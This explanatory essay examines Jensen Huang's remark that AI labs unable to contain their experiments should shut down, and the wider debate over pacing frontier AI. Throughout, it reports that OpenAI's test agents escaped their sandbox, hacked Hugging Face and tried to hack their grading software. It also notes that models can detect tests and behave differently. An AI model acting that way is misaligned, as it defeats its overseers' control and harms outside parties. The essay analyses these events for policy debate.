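# Jensen Huang's Statement That AI Labs Must Shut Down if They Cannot Contain Their Models

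## What Huang said and what he was answering

Jensen Huang co-founded the American chip company Nvidia 33 years ago and was still its chief executive when The New York Times published an interview with him on 23 September 2026. He told Ezra Klein, who hosts a podcast for the paper's opinion section, that AI labs with no way to contain their experiments would have to close. The interview took place during a public dispute over whether the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, should slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, had called for a slowdown about ten days earlier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had taken his side, according to 凤凰网's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026). Huang thought the labs were reasoning badly, and his statement about closing them was part of his reply. He has since left Nvidia, which announced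 his resignation on 12 November 2026.

Nvidia sells the labs their main tool, graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations at once. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) describes them as the backbone of the systems that train and run the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic are customers, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). On a podcast in October, Huang estimated that frontier labs account for 25% to 30% of the demand for computing that Nvidia serves. According to 砺石's *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the conversation, he counted five or six such labs, including Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, which became a customer only this year. He said the rest of the demand divides about equally between older kinds of computing,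 such as fraud detection for card companies, and thousands of start-ups and newer cloud firms.

So Huang was talking about shutting down some of Nvidia's largest customers, though by his count they bring in less than a third of its business. Nvidia also now owns Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models and the victim of the incident Klein asked him about.

### Agents, sandboxes, containment and alignment

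An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running code and using tools, websites or other software. When it goes wrong, it may already have done something on a computer, rather than just given somebody a bad answer as a chatbot would. Huang is impatient with the mystery around the word. In *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the Klein interview, he describes an agent as software with an objective function (a measure of how well it is doing) that makes a plan and optimises towards the goal. He sees several agents working together as distributed computing, which engineers have dealt with for decades.

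Containment means keeping a model under test from acting on computers or networks outside the test. Developers usually do this by running the model in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. Containment fails if the model finds a way out of the sandbox.

Alignment, unlike containment, means making a model pursue what its developers intend, by means they would accept. An agent told to make a program pass its tests could repair the program or delete the tests. Both meet the stated objective, but the programmer wanted only the repair. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. Good containment limits the damage from bad alignment, because an agent that takes a forbidden route inside a sound sandbox harms nothing outside it. When both fail, the agent harms someone who had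 no part in the test.

### The exchange

Klein interviewed Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and much of the interview was about an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Many people in the field took this as a warning about losing control of AI. Huang told Klein that it revealed two engineering problems: the testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had adequately told the agents which routes to their objective were forbidden.

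Klein then asked what should happen if a lab does not know how to align its system. Huang answered, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product." He compared the lab to a company building a robotaxi that cannot cope with some difficult road condition. *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the comparison at length. Huang granted that "these cars are not programmed, they're trained", so the engineers may have no idea how to make them safe enough for the road. He still held that a company without a solution should keep the car off the road.

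Klein responded with the good point that the system that attacked Hugging Face was still an experiment, and OpenAI had not released it. A robotaxi can't hit anyone while it stays in the garage, but these agents reached another company's computers during a test. A rule about shipping doesn't cover harm done before a product ships.

Huang then moved from the product to the lab. In 冷眸's account, he first said that after such a failure a lab should find the root cause, work out a solution, and change its process to prevent a recurrence. If a lab knows what the problem is but hasn't solved it yet, that is still engineering. He then made the statement that reached the news, which he introduced as "the alternative". If the labs instead say "There is no way to contain our experiments, there's just no way", and that whenever they test a model "it will get out, and it will damage the world", he said,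 "I think the answer is that we have to shut the labs down."

His reasons were the damage to humanity and the legal liability. Klein then raised a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who wrote that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang did not accept that argument, saying, "These are companies with agency." Dina also reports him saying he had not heard before of the head of a company wanting antitrust and product liability rules lifted before slowing down.

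Klein tried once more, asking what should happen if a company had lost control of the technology it was developing, rather than having trouble with a particular product. Huang answered about his own company, promising that Nvidia would close if it were out of control.

### Withholding, repairing and closing

Huang had by then named three remedies: withholding a release, repairing the lab's procedures, and closing the lab. Withholding a release protects customers and the public from a finished model, but the lab continues training and testing and may still use the model internally. Development also continues while a lab repairs its procedures, for example by tightening the sandbox, stating more fully what the agent must not do, or adding a check before the next run. Only closing the lab would end development and stop further experiments.

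Huang reserved closure for a narrow case. His condition concerns experiments, so a dangerous product does not meet it. There must also be "no way" to contain the experiments, which is a much stronger condition than a failure of containment. If a lab's agents have escaped but it says it has found the flaw and is fixing it, then on Huang's account it has a repair to make and need not close. The condition also depends on what the labs "say", meaning the lab itself must admit that it cannot contain its experiments. In that sentence, Huang does not name an outside judge who could overrule a lab's denial, or explain who "we" are.

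Huang spoke more loosely elsewhere in the interview. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* (董), a second Chinese account, reports him saying that labs which believe they have lost control should release nothing until they regain it. That is milder than what he prescribed for Nvidia in what sounds like the same situation. He probably meant that a lab should hold back its products if it can regain control and close if it can't, which would make the two statements consistent. Applying that rule depends heavily on the lab knowing, at the time, whether it can regain control.

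Huang plainly did not believe that any lab had no way to contain its experiments. Three weeks later he told audiences in Europe that agents can be contained and that the technology is "completely in our control" (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*). His remark to Klein is best read as a dilemma for the labs. Either they can contain their experiments and should get on with them and stop asking for special treatment, or they cannot, and a slowdown is far too little. This leaves out the possibility that a lab contains nearly all of its tests, fails now and then, and is unsure whether its methods will hold for the next, more capable model. Such a lab could not truthfully say that there is "no way", but it also could not promise that nothing will get out.

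### What the headlines did to the condition

Most readers saw the remark in a headline. The English-language headlines kept a condition, but not always Huang's. Gizmodo's headline for Dellinger's story came closest, with labs having to close if companies can't contain their models. On the computing site Tom's Hardware, the headline of Roach (2026) began *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* and continued "if AI experiments are unsafe". TechSpot's headline referred to labs that "can't control their systems".

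Each of the last two paraphrases sets a much lower bar for closing a lab than Huang did, though both look harmless. Huang used "unsafe" to describe a product that a company is about to launch, and his remedy was "to not launch the product". The Tom's Hardware headline turns that reason for withholding a product into a reason for closing the lab. OpenAI could not control its system in any ordinary sense on the day its agents got into Hugging Face, so a reader who saw only the TechSpot headline could fairly conclude that Huang wanted OpenAI to close. But he had just told Klein that the same incident called for finding the root cause and improving the process.

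Dellinger's opening paragraph changes the condition in another way, describing Huang's idea as shutting the labs if the people inside them "really are on the verge of destroying the world". This replaces a question about test procedures, which an engineer could in principle check, with one about the fate of humanity, on which Huang and the labs' own staff were never likely to agree.

### His other statements

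Huang spoke about AI safety often in these months. The remark to Klein reads differently beside what he said before and after it.

- 23 July 2026: in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) he urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and he dismissed some of the AI futures they were hearing about as "science fiction".
- 14 September, All-In Summit, Los Angeles: companies should pause or pace their work if they feel that their company is out of control. This is a paraphrase by Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. At the same event, 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*, has him calling estimates of the chance of extinction made up. He also said there that a company may use AI to improve its AI in-house, so long as it tests the result before release.
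- 15 September, Dreamforce, the San Francisco conference of the software company Salesforce: "We don't need any new laws", a line that Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, set against Amodei's appeal from the same stage. Huang said that market forces were already at work, and that a company without confidence in a product's safety should not release it.
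- 18 September, CBS News: there is a 0% chance that AI ends the world by 2030. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) led with his wish to see the technology developed "as fast as we can".
- 23 September, The Ezra Klein Show: labs that have no way to contain their experiments must close.
- 14 October, in Europe: agents can be contained, and Nvidia would cut off a customer that was building unsafe AI, a remark that The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026) reported.

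Dina's headline dates the All-In remark to August, which looks like a mistake. President Trump called Huang while he was on stage for that talk, and 凤凰网 dates the call to the day before the Dreamforce appearance.

Dina also sees a reversal between the All-In remark and the CBS interview, since pausing when a company feels out of control is close to what the labs' own proposals ask for, and going as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else" is the opposite. That is a fair point about tone, but the two statements are compatible in substance. At All-In, Huang left the judgement to each company, and on CBS he also said that the industry would never ship products before they were ready. Throughout September he rejected the idea that a company must wait for its rivals, or for a new law, before it slows down. The larger change came between All-In and the Klein interview. On 14 September he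 said that a company that felt out of control should pause or pace itself. Nine days later he was talking about closing labs, and he had made the condition correspondingly stricter, from a feeling of lost control to experiments that nobody can contain.

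## Huang's case: safety is engineering and companies can stop themselves

Huang never set out his case in order. He made it in pieces, partly to Klein and partly on conference stages. Put together in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. An agent is software that people have given an objective. It has no will of its own.
2. If an agent escapes from a test, or reaches its objective by a forbidden route, somebody isolated it badly or specified its task badly.
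3. Engineers can find and correct both kinds of fault, given time and money.
4. Until they have done so, the chief executive is free to hold the product back and to keep the system away from outside computers.
5. The law already makes a company answer for harm, so the chief executive has a reason to use that freedom.
6. So a lab that can correct its faults needs no agreement with its rivals, and no relief from the law, before it slows down.
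7. A lab that says it cannot correct them should close, because the damage would be too great.

Point 4 is slightly broader than what Huang usually said about products. But in 冷眸's account, he also said that a system should not touch the outside world until it is ready, which covers tests as well.

### Software with an objective

Huang dislikes words that make agents sound alive. When Klein talked about systems that relentlessly pursue a reward, Huang objected that persistence takes willpower and AI has only electrical power. He said programmers have talked for decades about spawning a process, putting it to sleep and killing it, and nobody mistook the process for a person. He thinks calling the process an agent doesn't change what it is.

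This is a fair complaint about vocabulary, but it doesn't make the agents safer. OpenAI's agents had no willpower and still got into Hugging Face. The useful part of the premise is that an escape has a cause engineers can look for.

Huang also plays down recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Engineers have long used software to design computers, which then run the software for designing the next ones. 冷眸 reports him explaining that an agent now does a task, reviews what it did, tries other approaches and stores the best one as a skill or a memory. Developers can later train the next model on that material. Huang accepts that this process is happening and getting faster. His safeguard, as at the All-In Summit, is testing before release, since no business could tolerate software that might change at any moment while in use, but such testing does little about an accident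 inside the lab.

Huang is sure that engineers can fix the faults partly because he doesn't see safety as a separate subject. According to 董, he argues that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that alignment and evaluation are part of progress in AI. In his account, things are going wrong now because the labs spent more than a decade trying to make AI useful at all, so they put nearly everything into capability. Now people use it, he says, and research labs staffed with excellent engineers are having to learn how to run a product company.

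The story is plausible, but it doesn't fully establish point 3. Even if every escape has a cause, engineers may keep finding new ones. Software companies have understood most kinds of security flaw for decades and still issue patches every month. That is tolerable because the typical flaw does limited harm before it is patched. For point 3 to hold, the same must be true of agents that look for flaws themselves, and Huang mostly assumes that it is.

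### The robotaxi

The robotaxi comparison supports point 4, since a company can keep a car off the road without knowing how to fix it. TechSpot reports that Huang did not accept the idea that about 400 million Americans were pushing the labs to ship untested products. The labs say the pressure comes from their rivals, not the public.

The comparison is sound about who makes the decision, since nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has to press the button. But robotaxi companies are an odd example for a man who wants no new laws, because they don't make the decision alone. In October 2023, after a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit and dragged a pedestrian, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits without needing the company to say it had lost control.

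A robotaxi company can also judge safety by crashes per mile. At the All-In Summit, Huang said that self-driving cars have a tenth of the accident rate of human drivers, according to 龙. Labs have no comparable measure for deciding when an agent is fit to leave the sandbox, and it is hard to say what the human baseline would be.

In Huang's car example from the Klein interview, the manufacturer has to adapt, but in June he had used cars to describe how the public adapted. He told the Associated Press that society once saw cars as killers of children, then responded with sidewalks, crosswalks and a rule against playing in the street. Boak (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*, reports the remark as part of Huang's case for new social norms around AI.

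### Verification in chips and in models

Verification means testing and checking a design before release. Chipmakers do a great deal of it because they can't patch silicon once a factory has made it. Some engineers write the design in a language that describes circuits. Others simulate it, run test programs on the simulation and, for some parts, prove mathematically that the circuit meets its specification. Intel's verification missed a flaw in the Pentium processor's division unit, which led in 1994 to a replacement programme and a charge of $475 million.

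Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI labs put about 80% into capability. Dina reports that he expects the labs' balance to reverse and thinks the computing they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. That growth would also be good for GPU sales. The figures are loose, and Huang was estimating other companies' budgets from the outside. 董 gives them as shares of research and development resources, not of effort, and reports Huang as saying that the balance needs to reverse, not that it will.

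Developers train AI models rather than designing them line by line, but the comparison still carries over well to the sandbox. People wrote the sandbox, and its specification is short (nothing gets out except through approved channels). Engineers can check it much as they would check a chip, though they must allow for an agent that is actively looking for a gap.

The comparison is much weaker for the model inside the sandbox. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, so there is no design drawing that an engineer could compare with part of the model. There isn't much of a specification either, because nobody has written the requirement that a model do what its developers intend, by means they would accept, in a form that a simulator could check. Testers instead run the model on many tasks and look for bad behaviour, so a clean result covers only the tasks they thought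 of. Models can also pick up signs that they are being tested and behave differently, which a chip's division unit can't do. And unlike a chip, an agent that stores skills and memories keeps changing after it passes its tests.

Huang conceded to Klein, when discussing cars, that training is different. But he didn't address the fact that testing an agent can itself be dangerous. A faulty chip in a simulator harms nobody, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. If the labs follow Huang's advice and do ten times as much evaluation, they will run many more experiments with unreleased agents, and each one will need a sandbox that can contain the agent.

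Nvidia's record with chips is therefore poor evidence that the same share of effort on verification would make a lab's models safe. If anything, the labs need more verification than Nvidia does, because sampling gives weaker assurance than proof.

### How fast is "as fast as we can"?

One complaint is that Huang told companies both to pause if they felt out of control and to go as fast as they could. The two instructions are consistent if a company may go only as fast as it can verify, which by his 80/20 figures could be a good deal slower than today.

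Suppose a lab has 100 units of effort and spends 80 on capability and 20 on verification. If it reverses the ratio without growing, capability work falls to 20 units, a quarter of what it was. If verification instead grows tenfold, to 200 units, and makes up 80% of the new total, capability gets 50 units, a fall of more than a third. To keep capability work at 80 units, the lab would have to quadruple in size and do sixteen times as much verification. This calculation is crude, because effort isn't the same as progress and these companies are growing quickly. Still, a lab that took Huang's advice might well slow down its capability work, which is roughly what the labs were asking for. They disagree with him about whether one company can do it while the others don't.

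Huang's instructions fail when a lab misjudges whether it is in control. Dina points out that going fast and never shipping early are separate claims, and that a company can avoid shipping early while failing to notice that it is losing control of something in-house. A lab whose tests missed the problem will feel in control, so under Huang's rule it should go at full speed.

### Audits, existing law and exemptions

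Huang accepts more oversight than "We don't need any new laws" suggests. He backed third-party safety audits, which the lab employees' letter had asked for, and according to 冷眸 he compared them to the independent audits that financial firms undergo. He wants the authorities to use their existing powers: "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it." In June he had gone further and told Boak that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards. 龙 reports that Huang dismissed the predictions in Amodei's essay but thought the part on safety deserved to be taken seriously.

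Huang's comparison to financial audits implies a legal requirement, which he seems not to notice. US securities law requires listed companies to hire auditors, and after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors too. Where no law requires AI labs to submit to outside audits, safety audits modeled on financial ones would need a new law. Without it, the lab chooses the auditor, sets the scope, and can ignore the result.

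Huang opposes giving AI companies relief from the law. In 董's account, he finds it absurd that companies should describe their technology as too powerful to control and then ask for exemptions on that ground. This is a strong argument against relief from product liability, because a company that doesn't pay for harm has less reason to prevent it. It is weaker against antitrust relief, because two labs that agreed to slow down together would still be liable for whatever their agents did. To reject antitrust relief, Huang has to rely on point 6, that a lab can slow down on its own, but the labs deny this.

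According to 冷眸, Huang also thinks that the United States and China should cooperate on AI safety, because unsafe work in either country can harm everyone. This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. Unsafe work at one San Francisco lab can surely harm everyone too, so it isn't obvious why a careful lab wouldn't also need an understanding with a careless one.

### The dispute with Hinton

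Klein also asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys society at about 10%. "I would tell Geoff that it's irresponsible to say all that," Huang replied, adding that a number doesn't become science because a scientist says it. Hinton was not alone in warning about AI. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) set the interview beside the warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the United Nations at the time.

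Huang's main example is radiology. Hinton once advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within about five years, but hospitals now want more of them. Huang explains this by distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose. Reading scans is a task, while the purpose is to diagnose patients. He argues that once software reads the scans, a hospital can treat more patients and therefore needs more doctors. He worries that forecasts like Hinton's persuade young people that a degree is pointless. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him calling predictions of doom "hurtful".

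Hinton's radiology prediction is a good example of an expert being wrong about jobs, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. According to 凤凰网, Huang himself says AI now analyses medical images better than people do. So Hinton was broadly right about what the technology would be able to do, though not about when, and wrong about what hospitals would do with it. His warning about extinction depends mostly on what AI will be able to do and whether people can control it.

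Huang gave a longer list of false alarms at the All-In Summit. According to 龙, it included the forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code and the belief that the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. The forecast now looks early more than wrong, since AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. Huang's inclusion of GPT-2 sits awkwardly with his advice that companies in doubt should hold back, because OpenAI withheld the full version for about nine months in 2019 when it was unsure of the risks.

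Hinton had conceded part of Huang's point before Klein raised it. In September he told Business Insider that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, but that nobody really knows how to make one. He answered Huang directly in an October interview with The Guardian, recounted in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (字母榜, 2026), and gave an estimate of 10% to 20% over the next few decades. He said he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as something people would have called science fiction a few years ago, and argued that if AI takes over there will be no second chance. *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (新浪, 2026) reported on 1 December that he had answered the charge of irresponsibility by saying that researchers who believe AI may threaten human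 survival would be irresponsible to keep quiet.

Huang is right that no model or body of data produces Hinton's 10%. But none produces his own 0% either, and that is a stronger claim because it leaves no room for error. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since Huang's runs to 2030 and Hinton's covers decades. The two men disagree about what to do without a reliable estimate. In Hinton's analogy, the passenger stays out of the car. Huang wants evidence before anyone raises the alarm. That standard is reasonable for most technologies, because the first accidents provide the evidence and leave people able to use it.

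### Whether any lab could meet the condition

In July, Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He could believe that and still expect that some lab will one day have to close. His condition for closing was that experiments get out and damage the world, and agents could do a great deal of damage without killing anyone, for instance if a lab failed to keep them off other people's computers.

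Points 2 and 3 do more to keep the condition from ever being met. If every escape is by definition an engineering fault, and engineers can correct such faults, no escape can ever show that a lab has "no way" to contain its experiments. Even after a fifth break-in, a lab that wanted to stay open could truthfully point to a root cause and a plan to fix it.

The condition would have some force if it set a limit, such as a maximum number of escapes or a deadline for the lab to show an outsider that its repair works. The auditors Huang supports could check compliance. He doesn't seem to have connected the two ideas, and someone would still need the power to act on what the auditors found.

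## The labs' case: no company can safely slow down alone

Huang was responding to a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", when he told Klein that a lab can slow down without its rivals. Employees of the frontier labs published the letter on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They use "pacing" to mean controlling how fast the best models improve, which may involve slowing down but need not involve stopping.

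### What the employees asked for

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reprinted the employees' letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need "the option to buy time". But competition puts each company and each country under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow them all together. The employees' one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

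This is a modest request, since signing committed nobody to slowing down, now or ever. Dean Ball, who heads a strategy team at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the wording was much too soft. He said a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this badly about whether it was safe.

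The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and Fortune (2026) put the total above 1,300 in September. It had support from management as well as staff. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Musk's lab was notably absent. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, almost a quarter of the signatories are anonymous.

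The letter doesn't contain the request that Huang found so strange, for relief from antitrust law or product liability. It doesn't mention third-party audits either, although Dina counts them among the parts of the letter that Huang backed. It was Amodei who proposed outside evaluators.

The employees wrote that labs are under pressure, not that they are unable to slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, commented that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally". So when Huang replied that these are "companies with agency", he was rebutting a claim the letter doesn't make, since a company can be free to slow down and still have a good reason not to.

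### Amodei's plan and Altman's answer

In September, Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the labs should slow the improvement of their models' capabilities now. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which he thinks the agents behaved as a swarm, a group devoted to a single goal. They attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the software grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would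 be a large escalation from breaking into a couple of companies, and he offers the dates more as a worry than a calculation. But he also says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to blame the incident solely on one lab's carelessness.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone.
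2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic's commitment shows that a lab can take some burdensome safety measures alone. But Amodei wants other labs to join in slowing capability work, because a lab that slowed down alone would lose its lead. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that labs could take that time without giving up commercial advantage if they coordinated.

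Rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so he also asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, explains that the waiver would let competitors discuss safety, and that governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. A US waiver would not protect companies in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

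Altman agreed with Amodei almost immediately and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk posted, "Dario is right." But *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for new laws or for relief from antitrust rules. A day later Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, said that it had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. Altman was therefore closer to Huang than to Amodei on the need for special permission, but he still wasn't proposing that OpenAI slow down alone.

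Amodei came close to answering Huang in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is similar to Huang's own rule for closing a lab. Huang had also complained of company heads who wanted product liability lifted, but by November, at least, that wasn't Amodei's position. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that he disagrees with "those who claim that liability is enough alone to ensure safety".

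### A game with two labs

Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both refuse. A small example with invented payoffs makes the labs' argument precise. Each number is what the outcome is worth to the lab itself, and higher is better.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
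|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab A expects its rival to pause, it can pause too and get 3, or continue and get 4. If it expects its rival to continue, it gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. So it continues in either case. Lab B reasons the same way, so they end up with 1 each, although both were free to pause and get 3 each.

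In Huang's case, continuing also carries an expected liability, L, which is the chance that the lab will have to pay for harm multiplied by the amount. Continuing is now worth 4 − L if the rival pauses and 1 − L if the rival continues, while pausing is still worth 3 and 0. Pausing is therefore better in both cases when L is greater than 1. A lab then pauses whatever its rival does, so nobody needs a waiver.

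On this reading, Huang and the labs disagree about the size of L. TechSpot quotes Huang as telling Klein that a lab with uncontainable experiments must close because "the liability's incredible". The labs talk as though L were less than 1. Amodei's own forecast gives Huang's view some support. If one unit in the table is worth $10 billion and a lab puts the chance of having to pay for a disaster at 5%, L exceeds 1 once the damages exceed $200 billion, and Amodei was talking about hundreds of billions. It is uncertain whether a court would make a lab pay that much.

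There is a single threshold only because of the payoffs chosen, though. Suppose instead that pausing alone is ruinous because investors and staff leave, so the lab gets −2 rather than 0. A lab will still pause alongside its rival if L is above 1, but L must now exceed 3 for it to pause while the rival continues. When L is between 1 and 3, each lab wants to do whatever the other does, so it can sincerely say that it would slow down if its rivals did.

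Amodei's waiver makes much more sense in this second game. Permission to talk achieves little in the first, because each lab would promise to pause and then continue. In the second, each lab wants to keep its promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and outside evaluators with desks at both companies could provide that trust.

### What the game leaves out

The most obvious omission is China. A Chinese lab may be beyond the reach of American courts, so its L could stay near zero however strict those courts become. If L is greater than 1 for the American lab only, the American lab pauses, the Chinese lab continues, and the payoffs are 0 and 4. Axios reports that US labs and policymakers fear this result from a unilateral slowdown, as Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) close the gap. Amodei proposes continuing to restrict chip exports while seeking an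 understanding with Beijing, and Mowshowitz reports him arguing that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. If so, a lab that pauses alone loses less than the game assumes, at least against Chinese rivals, which also helps Huang's side of the argument.

The labs also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they both agree to pause, and that if either breaks the pause, both will continue from then on. A lab that keeps pausing gets 3 every round, while one that cheats gets 4 once and 1 every round after that. If a lab values each round at a fraction d of the round before, keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/3. Most companies care about next year at least a third as much as this year, so the labs could hold back without any liability. But each lab must be able to see whether the other is cheating, and the later rounds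 must still be worth something. Automated AI research threatens the second condition, because if one round's lead lets a lab build its successor models far faster than anyone else, its rival's retaliation will come too late to matter.

In the game, both labs also know the payoffs. Real labs have to guess how dangerous their next model is, and the lab with the lowest guess will continue, so even an industry of cautious labs could move at the speed of its most optimistic member. The guesses are likely to be poor because, according to a Google DeepMind employee who signed the letter as Xerxes, researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

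Finally, labs usually have options between pausing and continuing at full speed. Amodei's pacing, for example, would let training go on. He also describes a "race to the top", in which a lab's good practices attract recruits and customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. That raises the payoff of caution, much as liability lowers the payoff of carelessness. The simple game predicts that neither lab will ever pause, but OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, so something the table leaves out evidently favored pausing.

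### The objection that a joint slowdown is a cartel

The table leaves out customers. To a subscriber, a pause by both labs looks like rivals agreeing to improve their products more slowly. On 18 September, five days before the Klein interview appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, alleging such an agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged injury as one to paying subscribers.

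In Buist v. Anthropic, the plaintiffs are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and an order stopping the conduct. Stan points out that they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and that they don't accuse the labs of faking their safety concerns. They argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the proposal, Altman's reply as the acceptance, and Lehane providing the confirmation. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

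Public agreement with a rival's essay is weak evidence of a contract to slow down. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is better evidence that the labs were cooperating, though they could have been working on safety tests without agreeing on how fast to develop models. The distinction between safety work and an agreement on speed probably matters most in the legal argument. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the US antitrust agencies that the central question is whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Sharing test results should easily meet that standard, but an agreed limit on how fast models improve looks like suppressed innovation, whatever the motive.

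In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The labs' argument is uncomfortably close to the society's. Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from plainly beneficial cooperation. So the labs have a real legal problem, and Huang was too quick to treat their request for relief as an excuse.

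The labs' case doesn't establish that they should get an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, though Amodei had described his waiver differently. "Moat-digging" means that the leaders want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also want safety talks, under a different structure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. That company would keep its lead if every lab slowed down equally.

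In a social media post that The Code archived, Anthropic said it preferred a form of pacing that would restrain only the very best models, not those catching up. Such a rule would shrink the leaders' advantage, so it would work poorly as a cartel. It would also let less careful companies approach the frontier while the careful ones waited.

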